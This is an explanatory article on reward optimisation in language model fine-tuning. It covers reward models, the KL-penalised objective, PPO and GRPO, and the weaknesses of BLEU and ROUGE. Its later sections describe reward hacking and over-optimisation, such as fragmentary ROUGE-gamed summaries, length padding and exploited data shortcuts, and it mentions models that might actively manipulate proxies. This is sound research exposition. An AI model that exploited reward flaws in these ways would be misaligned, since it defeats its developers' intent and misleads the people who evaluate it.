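# Reward misspecification and adjustable reward trade-offs in language model fine-tuning

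## How language models are fine-tuned on rewards

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. It produces answers, summaries or translations by drawing one token after another from those probabilities. Developers usually build a model in three stages. Pre-training teaches the network to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. Supervised fine-tuning continues this training on a far smaller set of good responses, so that the model learns to answer questions and follow instructions. In the last stage, reward optimisation, the model generates its own responses and a scoring procedure gives each one a number, the reward. A reinforcement learning algorithm then changes the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, so that responses with high rewards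 become more likely.

The reward is an imperfect proxy for what people want. BLEU and ROUGE, which count word overlap with a reference text, can rate a worse response above a better one, and so can a reward model, a network that predicts which of two outputs people prefer. People also want different things from the same model, so a developer who trains on one reward gives everyone the same balance between, say, thoroughness and brevity. Researchers have responded by training on several rewards in a way that allows the balance between them to be chosen when the model is used.

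### What a reward adds to imitation

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, took GPT-3, a pre-trained model from OpenAI, through the two later stages. Their supervised stage used about 13,000 prompts with example responses. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, including rankings of model responses to 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on those rankings. Reinforcement learning then used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, because the reward model supplied the scores. The labellers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Current recipes keep much of this structure. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and direct preference optimisation (DPO) as the main techniques after pre-training.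 DPO fits the model to comparisons between responses without a separate reward model.

Supervised fine-tuning has a blind spot that more examples don't obviously cure. For a prompt $x$ and an example response $y$, it minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ the part of the response before token $t$. Every token contributes its own term, and the size of that term depends only on how improbable the model found the token. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that this treats an invented fact and a harmless choice between synonyms as the same kind of error. The loss also pushes the model to imitate bad examples along with good ones. And during training the model always continues a text that a person wrote, whereas in use it continues its own, mistakes included.

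A reward scores the whole output, so two summaries with almost no words in common can both score well, and a fluent summary with a false claim can score badly. *Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) likewise credits reward training with handling multiple correct answers and allowing negative feedback, which imitation lacks. Training on whole-output rewards predates chatbots. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) used BLEU and ROUGE-2 as rewards, given only at the end of the generated sequence, and noted that any other metric could replace them.

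### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Many qualities of a text can't be measured with a formula, so developers ask people to judge them, mostly by comparing outputs. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained numerical scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful as such scores in synthetic tests.

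To build a reward model, Stiennon's team started from a supervised fine-tuned model and added a final layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The usual way to connect that number to human choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring one response depend on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

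Here $y_w$ is the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected. Training minimises $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, averaged over all comparisons. If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability of the labeller's choice is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13, and training moves the scores towards the labeller's order.

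The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score does not change the result, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set a zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero.

The formula also ignores which labeller made each choice. Suppose 73% of labellers prefer response A to response B. The best-fitting gap between the scores is then $\log(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1 point. The gap would be the same if every labeller leaned slightly towards A, or if three quarters strongly preferred A and one quarter strongly disliked it. The 73% figure is realistic, since Ouyang's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Reward models in the same project predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other labellers with 69.6%.

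### The objective

With a reward in hand, the standard objective for the last stage is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward, the average score of the responses $y$ that the current model $\pi$ writes to prompts $x$ drawn from the collection $D$. The second term keeps the model near its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the supervised fine-tuned model. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the responses the current model writes. It is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it grows as the current model favours responses that the starting model would rarely give.

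The number β sets the price of that drift in units of reward. A response that is now twenty times as likely as it was at the start has a log ratio of about 3, so with β = 0.1 it carries a penalty of 0.3. The objective has an exact solution, which makes the role of β easier to see:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If two responses were equally likely before fine-tuning and their rewards differ by one point, the higher-scoring one becomes about 7 times as likely as the other at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1 it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so the model almost never produces the other.

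Stiennon and colleagues use the penalty to stop the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its responses similar to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores are somewhat reliable. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep text coherent and on topic, because their labellers judged only style. When they let a model drift further in a test with a known sentiment reward, the reward rose but the text became less natural. This was an early case of over-optimisation, which means training past the point where a higher reward still means a better output. Runs with the same β sometimes finished at quite different divergences, so for some experiments the team adjusted β during training to reach a target divergence.

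### How PPO and GRPO use the reward

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm used in all three of these OpenAI projects, uses one score for a whole response to adjust the probability of each token. A second network, the value model, estimates at each point in the response how much reward to expect from there on. The difference between the actual result and that estimate, called the advantage $A_t$, is positive for tokens that led to a better result than expected. PPO raises the probability of those tokens and lowers the probability of tokens with a negative advantage. To avoid changing these probabilities too much in one update, it maximises $\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$, where $\rho_t$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that the clipping removes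 the incentive to push the ratio outside the interval from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. With ε = 0.2, for example, the objective offers no further gain once a token with a positive advantage has become 20% more likely than before the update. In language model training, the KL penalty is usually subtracted from the reward at each token.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use the value model, which is typically about as large as the language model and hard to train when only the last token receives a score. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the method, has the model write a group of responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. The advantage of response $i$ is $(r_i - \text{mean})/\text{standard deviation}$, and every token in the response receives this value. If four answers to a maths problem earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean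 is 0.25 and the sample standard deviation is 0.5, so the correct answer gets an advantage of 1.5 and each wrong one gets −0.5. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about the reward from that group. *OR Else* (2026) accordingly notes that the quality of the estimate depends on the size of the group and the variety of its rewards. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods for the same reason. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 responses per question and added the KL penalty to the loss as a separate term, with a weight β of 0.04. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

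Fine-tuning methods differ in whether they include a KL penalty and in where the reward comes from. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) drops the penalty and scores mathematical answers with a rule-based checker. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) keeps the penalty and uses two language models to judge answers, the second only when the first is uncertain. Both algorithms accept any number as a reward without testing whether it is a good one.

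### Proxy reward and user's reward

A *proxy reward* is a computable score that training maximises in place of what users want. The *user's reward*, which some papers call the true reward, is the score that would reflect what a given user wants. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward misspecification* as a proxy's failure to preserve the order in which the true objective ranks outputs. If a user values response A at 5 and response B at 3, a proxy that scores them 50 and 30 still has the right order, but one that scores B above A is misspecified. This definition is a little lenient, because the training objective averages rewards and subtracts a penalty, so two proxies with the same order but different gaps between scores can produce different models. It does cover the worse failure, in which training makes the less wanted response more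 likely.

In their survey, Wang and colleagues count human comparisons, AI judges and automatic checkers as proxies. Even a checker that compares final answers with the known solution, which seems the safest of these, gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

Developers usually cannot train on the user's reward directly because, according to Rame and colleagues, nobody specifies it until the model is in use. One reason is that people's preferences differ, as the agreement rates among labellers show. The people who supply the data may also have different interests from the people who receive the answers. For example, a business customer may want to maximise the time people spend on its platform, which may not be what those people want. Ouyang and colleagues, who give this example, conclude that no single system can match everyone's preferences, and suggest models that developers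 could condition on the preferences of particular groups.

A person's priorities also change with the task. He, Yang and colleagues (2026) observe in *One Model for All* that the same person may want empathy in one conversation and efficient precision in the next. Ouyang's team likewise put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, because that was what the team really cared about.

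### Several rewards at once

If the user's reward is unknown, a developer can prepare several proxies $R_1, \dots, R_N$, each for a different quality, and choose later how much each one counts by setting coefficients. These are non-negative numbers that sum to 1, and the set of all such combinations is called the simplex. For two rewards, the simplex is a line segment from (1, 0), where only the first counts, to (0, 1), where only the second does. For three rewards, it is a triangle. The symbol μ denotes coefficients that multiply rewards, as in the weighted sum $\mu_1 R_1 + \mu_2 R_2$, and λ denotes coefficients that apply to models.

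The table gives invented scores for four summarisation models on two rewards.

| Model | Completeness | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 4 |

Model B scores higher than model D on both rewards, so B is said to dominate D. A user who cares only about these two qualities has no reason to pick D. The choice between A, B and C depends on the user's priorities. If the weighted sum describes those priorities, A is best when the coefficient on completeness is above 2/3, B when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and C when it is below 1/3.

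The *Pareto front* is the set of attainable results in which no reward can rise without another falling. Among these four models, it consists of A, B and C. Nobody knows the true front for a real language model, since better data or a better algorithm might beat every model trained so far. Rame and colleagues therefore define the front relative to the models that one shared training procedure can reach.

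Researchers compare sets of models using a single number, the *hypervolume*, which is the area (or, with more than two rewards, the volume) that a set dominates relative to a reference point. With the reference point at (0, 0), each model in the table covers a rectangle from the origin to its scores, and the hypervolume is the area that the rectangles cover together. This area is 44. Removing model B would reduce it to 34, but removing model D would not change it, because D's rectangle lies inside B's.

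Papers differ on whether a high or a low value is good. He and colleagues measure the area the models dominate, so their 14.176 is better than a competing method's 6.692. Rame and colleagues measure the area between the front and an ideal point, so in their comparison of two methods on news summaries, 0.340 is better than 0.367. In the table's example, with the ideal at (10, 10), this remaining area is 100 − 44 = 56, and it would grow to 66 without model B. Treating higher as better is more natural, and readers can assume it unless a paper uses the opposite convention. Even after correcting for the convention, values from different papers are not comparable, because they depend on the reference point and on the scale of the reward models.

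## What BLEU and ROUGE measure and what they miss

BLEU and ROUGE began as tools for comparing systems. Papineni and colleagues proposed BLEU for machine translation in 2002, and Lin published ROUGE for summarisation in 2004. Paying people to judge thousands of sentences after every change to a system is slow and expensive, so both metrics instead measure how much the output overlaps with references, which are texts that people wrote in advance for the same inputs.

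### The formulas

Both metrics count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. The phrase "the new budget" contains three 1-grams (also called unigrams), two 2-grams (bigrams) and one 3-gram (trigram). BLEU starts from precision, the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference:

$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in the output},\ \text{count of } g \text{ in the reference}\big)}{\sum_g \text{count of } g \text{ in the output}},$$

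where $g$ runs over all the different n-grams in the output. The minimum in the numerator is known as clipping. Without it, an output consisting of the word "the" seven times would have perfect unigram precision against any reference that contains "the". If the reference has "the" twice, clipping reduces this to 2/7.

BLEU takes the geometric mean of the precisions for n = 1 to 4 and multiplies it by a brevity penalty, BP:

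$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r. \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is the length of the output and $r$ the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a system could get high precision by producing only the few words most likely to match the reference. Scores run from 0 to 1, though researchers usually multiply them by 100 and call the units "BLEU points". For a test set, the counts and lengths are totals over all the sentences, so each system gets a single score.

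ROUGE-N starts from the reference instead. It measures recall, the share of the reference's n-grams that the output contains:

$$\text{ROUGE-N} = \frac{\text{clipped number of matching n-grams}}{\text{number of n-grams in the reference}}.$$

ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest list of words that appears in the same order in both the output and the reference, with gaps allowed. The length of the LCS divided by the length of the reference is the recall $R$, and divided by the length of the output it is the precision $P$. Many papers combine the two into an F-score, $2PR/(P+R)$, and do the same for ROUGE-N.

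Researchers also use two related metrics, METEOR and CIDEr, as rewards. METEOR matches individual words, including those that share a stem or are synonyms, and measures both recall and precision. CIDEr, designed for image captions, compares a caption's n-grams with those in several human captions and gives less weight to n-grams that are common across the dataset.

### One sentence, four outputs

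Suppose the reference is "the committee did not approve the new budget", which has eight words. The table scores four possible outputs against it.

| Output | Unigram precision | Unigram recall (ROUGE-1) | Brevity penalty | BLEU | ROUGE-L recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the committee did approve the new budget | 7/7 | 7/8 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 7/8 |
| the panel rejected the spending plan | 2/6 | 2/8 | 0.72 | 0 | 2/8 |
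| approve the new budget | 4/4 | 4/8 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 4/8 |
| approve the new budget the committee did | 7/7 | 7/8 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 4/8 |

The first output reverses the meaning of the reference and gets the highest scores in the table. All its words match, along with five of its six bigrams, three of its five trigrams and one of its four 4-grams. The geometric mean of these precisions is 0.59, and the penalty for being one word short lowers BLEU to 0.52. The second output is a fair paraphrase, but its only matches are the two occurrences of "the". With no matching bigrams, its geometric mean is zero. Even on unigrams alone, it would score 0.33 × 0.72 = 0.24, compared with 0.87 for the first output.

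Every n-gram in the third output, "approve the new budget", occurs in the reference, so its precision is perfect at all four lengths. But it contains only half of the reference's words, so its unigram recall is 1/2. Only the brevity penalty lowers its BLEU score. An output that repeats the whole reference and then adds eight unrelated words has perfect recall and a unigram precision of 1/2. Both outputs have a ROUGE-1 F-score of 0.67.

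The fourth output contains the same words as the first in a scrambled order, and its BLEU score is the same. ROUGE-L recall falls from 7/8 to 4/8, because the longest common subsequence is now only "approve the new budget". Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, explain why scrambling can leave BLEU unchanged. An output can be cut between any two neighbouring words that do not form a matching bigram, and rearranging the pieces loses no matches. An output of $k$ words with $b$ matching bigrams therefore has at least $(k-b)!$ orderings that score no lower. In their example, a translation with 18 words and 10 matching bigrams has 8! = 40,320 of them. Some translations from a strong system of the time had more than $10^{73}$. The number shrinks as an output gets closer to the reference, so this is less of a problem for good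 translations.

ROUGE also penalizes leaving out "not" no more than leaving out "new". Either omission gives a ROUGE-1 recall of 7/8 and a ROUGE-2 recall of 5/7, although only omitting "not" turns a rejection into an approval. Callison-Burch and colleagues make the same complaint about BLEU, which gives a missing content word no extra penalty. BLEU also treats words that match nothing as interchangeable, so in one of their examples, "black" and "helicopters" could replace "when" and "taken" without lowering the score.

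More references would help with paraphrases. If a second reference said "the panel rejected the spending plan", the second output would score perfectly. But this would not lower the first output's score, and it would allow an output to mix phrases from both references. BLEU was meant for several references, but *Tangled up in BLEU* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2020) notes that translation researchers had come to use only one. Most large summarisation datasets also have only one reference per document.

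### How well the scores agree with people

Ratings of real outputs are more useful evidence than constructed examples, which can make any metric look bad. *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (Böhm, Gao and colleagues, 2019) used 2,500 summaries of 500 news articles, with one summary from each of four systems and a human-written reference for every article. Five crowd workers rated each summary from −1 to 1, and the researchers compared the average rating for overall quality with the automatic scores.

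The ROUGE, BLEU and METEOR variants tested had Spearman correlations with human ratings, which compare rankings, of 0.26 to 0.32. Their Pearson correlations, which measure how close the relationship is to a straight line, were 0.28 to 0.31. A Pearson correlation of 0.3 means that a straight-line fit to the metric accounts for about 9% of the variation in human ratings. Metrics that compare texts using neural network embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) did only slightly better, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.34.

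Correlation measures agreement across the whole range of quality, but a reward has to identify the best outputs. Böhm and colleagues therefore tested how well the metrics identified good summaries, defined as those with an average rating of at least 0.5 that were also among the top two of the five for their article. Of the summaries that the ROUGE and BLEU variants picked out as good, only 39% to 42% actually were, and the metrics found 43% to 46% of all the good summaries. These results are poor, because at most two in five summaries could count as good, so random picks would have been right up to 40% of the time. Summaries with the highest possible human rating had about the same average ROUGE-2 score as those with lower ratings.

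One of the four systems in the study had been trained by reinforcement learning with ROUGE as the reward, so the study isn't purely a test of metrics that nobody is optimising. The reference summaries may also have lowered the correlations, because a reference matches itself perfectly even when raters think it is poor. Still, the results are bad enough that the metrics would probably be unreliable for judging individual summaries even without these two problems.

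### Why whole systems are easier to rank

Böhm and colleagues also report that ROUGE scores agree well with human judgements of which summarisation *system* is better. The scores are a poor guide to the quality of single summaries, but averaging them over many summaries removes much of the error.

A metric can be reliable for comparing systems even if it is nearly useless for comparing single outputs. Suppose one system's outputs should score one point higher on average than another's, but individual scores vary with a standard deviation of 10 points for reasons unrelated to quality, such as which synonym the reference uses. If these errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped, the better system's output gets the higher score on a single document about 53% of the time. Averaging over 2,000 documents reduces the standard deviation of the difference between the two systems' scores from 14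 points to about 0.3, and the better system then scores higher more than 99.9% of the time.

Averaging does not remove an error that affects all of a system's outputs in the same direction. Callison-Burch and colleagues found an example in a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, where the entry that human judges ranked first of seven came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had helped produce it by choosing among machine translations of each phrase and editing the result. In one sentence, it had "will not attend" where the reference had "would boycott", and "interfering" where the reference had "meddling". The judges gave this translation 5 and 4 out of 5 for adequacy, which is how much of the reference's meaning it conveyed. The entry that came second on BLEU had a similar number of matching n-grams for the same sentence, but garbled the meaning and got 3 and 2.

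The other six entries were all statistical systems trained on the same data, and most had been tuned to maximise BLEU. Among these six, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in adequacy ratings, but the figure fell to 14% when the edited entry was included. The same researchers then compared Systran, a system based on hand-written rules, with a statistical system that they had deliberately weakened by training it on 1/64 of the available data. The weakened system scored slightly higher on BLEU, but three judges' ratings of 300 sentences showed that BLEU vastly underestimated Systran's quality. The researchers concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing similar systems, but not for comparing very different ones.

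A single unusual system can also make a metric look better than it is, because any metric can tell a terrible system from a decent one and such extreme cases strongly affect Pearson's correlation. Mathur and colleagues studied the 2019 round of WMT, an annual translation competition in which people also rate the systems. They removed systems whose human scores were too far from the median, using a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect. For English to German, removing 2 of the 22 systems lowered BLEU's correlation with human scores from 0.97 to 0.81. For English to Kazakh, BLEU's correlation fell from 0.85 to 0.58. The correlation for YiSi-2, a metric that compares the translation with the source text, fell from 0.92 to −0.01 for English to German, so its high correlation came entirely from the two outliers.

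There is only weak evidence that metrics fail specifically on the best systems, which some researchers had suspected because correlations often dropped when only the top few were compared. In the German-to-English results, BLEU's ranking of the second- to fifth-best systems matched the human ranking exactly, but its correlation for the top four was −1. Mathur and colleagues attribute much of this instability to tiny samples of systems that are close in quality.

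Their comparison of 1,362 pairs of systems is more useful, because researchers usually use BLEU to compare systems. When a BLEU difference was statistically significant but smaller than 3 points, human raters found no significant difference in more than half of the pairs. Even at 3 to 5 points, about a quarter of the pairs were of similar quality. When BLEU showed no significant difference, people preferred one system in half of the pairs. Most papers at the time claimed gains of 1 or 2 points, which corresponded to a real improvement only about half the time.

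The researchers recommended replacing BLEU with newer metrics such as chrF, which compares sequences of characters, or ESIM, a trained neural network. These made fewer mistakes. But more than half of each metric's mistakes were shared by all five metrics in the comparison, so agreement among several metrics is weaker evidence than it appears.

GRPO trains a model by comparing individual outputs for the same prompt, and Böhm and colleagues found ROUGE unreliable for such comparisons. They argue that this unreliability misleads training, and they propose a reward learned from human ratings instead. Their best version, a small network that takes BERT embeddings of the article and the summary, matched human ratings significantly better than ROUGE did and needed no reference summary.

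### Learned metrics and reward models

Metrics trained on human ratings have since become common in evaluation, where they play much the same role as reward models do in training. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that the two research communities nevertheless work mostly separately. In his analysis of papers from 2021 to 2025, fewer than 10% of citations were between the two fields. He then ran two small experiments to see what each field might be missing.

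The first used a reward-model benchmark whose task is to identify which translation people rated higher. On the benchmark's hard cases, Gehrmann compared CometKiwi, a 550-million-parameter translation metric from 2022, with the two strongest language models in the benchmark's published results.

| Accuracy on hard cases (%) | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese |
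|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 |
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 |

The old metric clearly ranks first for translation into Chinese and nearly ties for first for translation into German. It ranks last for translation into English, trailing GPT-4o by 18 points on Chinese-to-English translation. These results support Gehrmann's point that researchers should include specialised metrics in such comparisons, but they don't show that specialised metrics are generally better.

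Gehrmann's second experiment compared automatic and human judgements of whether a summary's claims could be traced to the source article. It used 7,793 examples from SEAHORSE, a large collection of human judgements about summaries in several languages. A metric trained on SEAHORSE data correlated at 0.59 with the human answers. Language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 0.42 to 0.50 when given the same instructions as the human raters. The trained metric had the advantage of learning from the same kind of data, and Gehrmann cites other work in which language models did better. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other on 89% of the examples, while the human raters agreed on only 73%. He takes this to mean that the two models rely on similar features of the text, so a second model's agreement adds little assurance that a judgement is correct.

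Learned scorers have their own weaknesses, such as overrating long or confident-sounding answers. They are also often poorly calibrated, so the size of a score difference doesn't reliably show how much better one output is. Benchmarks that measure only how often a reward model scores the preferred output higher can miss this problem.

### Where n-gram rewards survive

Researchers used n-gram metrics as rewards for translation, summarisation and image captioning for years before reward models replaced them in most of this work. These metrics take almost no compute, and researchers still used ROUGE-1 as a training reward in 2026. Comparing strings also remains standard for maths problems, where a reward often only has to check whether the final answer matches a known one. This is much easier than scoring a translation or summary, because a correct number can be written in only a few ways.

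More surprisingly, BLEU can also work as a reward for general instruction following. *BLEUBERI* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, using GRPO with BLEU against a reference answer as the reward. The resulting model nearly matched one trained with a reward model on creative tasks, which should be especially difficult for this method because two good stories can share very few phrases. It scored 66.7, against 67.2 for the model trained with a reward model and 60.4 for one that only had supervised fine-tuning. Other overlap rewards, such as a combination of BLEU and ROUGE, gave comparable results in further tests. Random rewards gave no meaningful gain, so the benefit did not come simply from running GRPO.

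A metric that judges single outputs poorly can still train a model almost as well as a reward model, probably because training also averages over many prompts. When BLEU undervalues a good response because the reference used a different synonym, the error may push the model one way on one prompt and the opposite way on the next, so much of the effect cancels out. Errors that consistently favour the same habit, such as leaving out qualifications or writing to a certain length, do not cancel out, and the model can raise its score by adopting that habit.

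## What happens when an imperfect reward is optimised

Once a model has adopted such a habit, its outputs stop resembling the ones on which researchers checked the reward. For instance, ROUGE was weakly related to quality across the summaries that Böhm and colleagues studied. A model trained on ROUGE learns to write different summaries that score highly, and the relationship may be weaker still among those.

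This is an instance of Goodhart's law, usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". The economist Charles Goodhart published an early form of it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. AI researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) traces such cases to two overlapping causes: scoring rules that reward unwanted behaviour, and training environments with bugs or gaps that let the system skip the task. In ordinary fine-tuning, a language model writes one answer and receives one score, so it has little environment to exploit and the scoring rule is the main concern.

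### How selection weakens a correlation

The simplest way to optimise a reward is best-of-n sampling. The model writes n responses to the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. This changes the responses that users see without changing the model's parameters. A larger n selects more strongly for high reward.

Suppose the proxy reward equals quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve. Among responses with a given proxy score, the average quality is then

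$$\text{quality above average} = \text{proxy above average} \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If the errors have three times the variance of quality, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 1 point better, and the other 3 points are error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this regressional Goodhart, a name from Manheim and Garrabrant's earlier taxonomy. This effect makes the gains look bigger than they are. But a higher score still means a better response on average, so the effect can't explain why quality sometimes falls.

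Quality falls only if the relationship between score and quality changes as scores rise. Suppose the answers in the comparison data all have between 50 and 200 words, and the longer ones are usually better. A reward model could learn to score longer answers higher. Optimisation then pushes the language model towards answers of 800 words, which no labeller judged, and where the extra length may make answers worse. Gao and colleagues call this extremal Goodhart and think it is the main reason for the declines they measured.

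The inference can also fail on answers of ordinary length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and padding then raises the score without adding information (causal Goodhart). The taxonomy's remaining category, adversarial Goodhart, covers models that actively manipulate the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that their results might not hold for models that could.

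### ROUGE and BLEU as rewards

Researchers saw these problems in language models well before reward models became common. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained small recurrent networks to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They started with supervised training and then used ROUGE-L as a reward. At each step the model sampled a summary, and training made that summary more likely if it scored higher than the one the model would write by always choosing the most likely word. The researchers then showed human raters 100 articles with their summaries. Five people rated each summary without knowing which model had written it.

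| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability (1–10) | Relevance (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both objectives together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE-L alone had the best ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the worst readability. Its summaries often ended in fragments. One, about a Formula 1 race, ended with "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." but scored 50 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.58 for the supervised model's summary of the same article. Fragments can raise ROUGE-L because a common subsequence may have gaps, so matching words count whether or not they form a sentence. Relevance fell much less than readability, which makes sense for a reward that counts matching words and ignores grammar. When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward instead, the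 summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

Training on both objectives together fixed the readability problem but reduced the gain in ROUGE. The supervised term penalises ungrammatical text, because the human-written references contain very little of it. The KL penalty in later work has a similar effect.

In machine translation, the damage was less obvious. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016) wanted to raise BLEU, which is poorly suited to scoring single sentences. They instead used GLEU, the lower of n-gram precision and n-gram recall, as the reward, and kept a supervised term in the objective. For English to French, reward training raised the BLEU score of an eight-model ensemble from 40.35 to 41.16. Human raters, who scored 500 examples from 0 to 6, gave it 4.46 before reward training and 4.44 after.

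The team offered three possible explanations: too few examples, a BLEU gain too small for people to notice, or a real mismatch between BLEU and quality. The first two are quite plausible. An older phrase-based system in the same comparison had 37.0 BLEU and a human score of 3.87, so each BLEU point between it and the neural system corresponded to about 0.18 on the human scale. At that rate, a gain of 0.81 BLEU would raise the human score by about 0.14, which 500 examples might not reveal. The experiment therefore doesn't show that reward training made the translations worse, but it left the team doubtful enough to omit reward training from its experiments on Google's production data.

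In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues compared the effects of optimising summaries for ROUGE and for three learned reward models. They sampled summaries of Reddit posts from a supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters, selected the best of up to 2,048 according to each reward, and asked labellers to compare the selected summaries with human-written ones. Best-of-n selection uses only the order of the scores, so the rewards' different scales don't affect the comparison. Selecting on ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than selecting on any of the reward models, and at a substantially lower quality.

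The same project also shows a metric becoming less useful as models improve. ROUGE agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from the supervised models. On summaries from the model trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the learned reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time.

Learned rewards also failed, though only after more optimisation. When Stiennon's team trained models with PPO against an early reward model, light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse even though the reward model predicted continued improvement. With the weakest KL penalties, the reward model's scores eventually became anti-correlated with labellers' preferences.

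### Length and other shortcuts

Length is the best-known shortcut in reward models, and the bias can be hard to see because people often prefer longer answers too. Stiennon and colleagues tested for it by asking people to improve existing summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary longer, their larger reward model scored the edited version higher 89.2% of the time, and other people preferred it 88.6% of the time. When the edits made a summary shorter, people preferred the edited version 76.2% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 66.0% of the time. The paper's main text gives this last figure as 62.6%.

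Length also explains some of the human preference for these models' summaries. Labellers preferred the larger model's summaries to the human-written ones about 70% of the time, and this fell to about 65% after the researchers controlled for length, so most of the advantage did not come from length. Keeping summaries below 48 tokens probably helped by leaving the model little room to pad. Gao and colleagues report that optimised models in other experiments produced very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

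Other shortcuts are more specific to the data. Many Reddit posts ask for advice, so summaries of them often end with a question. Stiennon's team took reference summaries from a forum where people share embarrassing stories and do not ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their smaller reward model preferred the version with the added question about two thirds of the time. A bigger reward model makes fewer mistakes overall, but it can still add new ones. Their larger model usually preferred the original summary, but it chose a post's title over the same title written twice only 58.4% of the time, compared with 84.6% for the smaller model.

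### The over-optimisation curves

Measuring the rise and fall of quality precisely would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimised a language model against each proxy. They could then easily check the gold score of any response.

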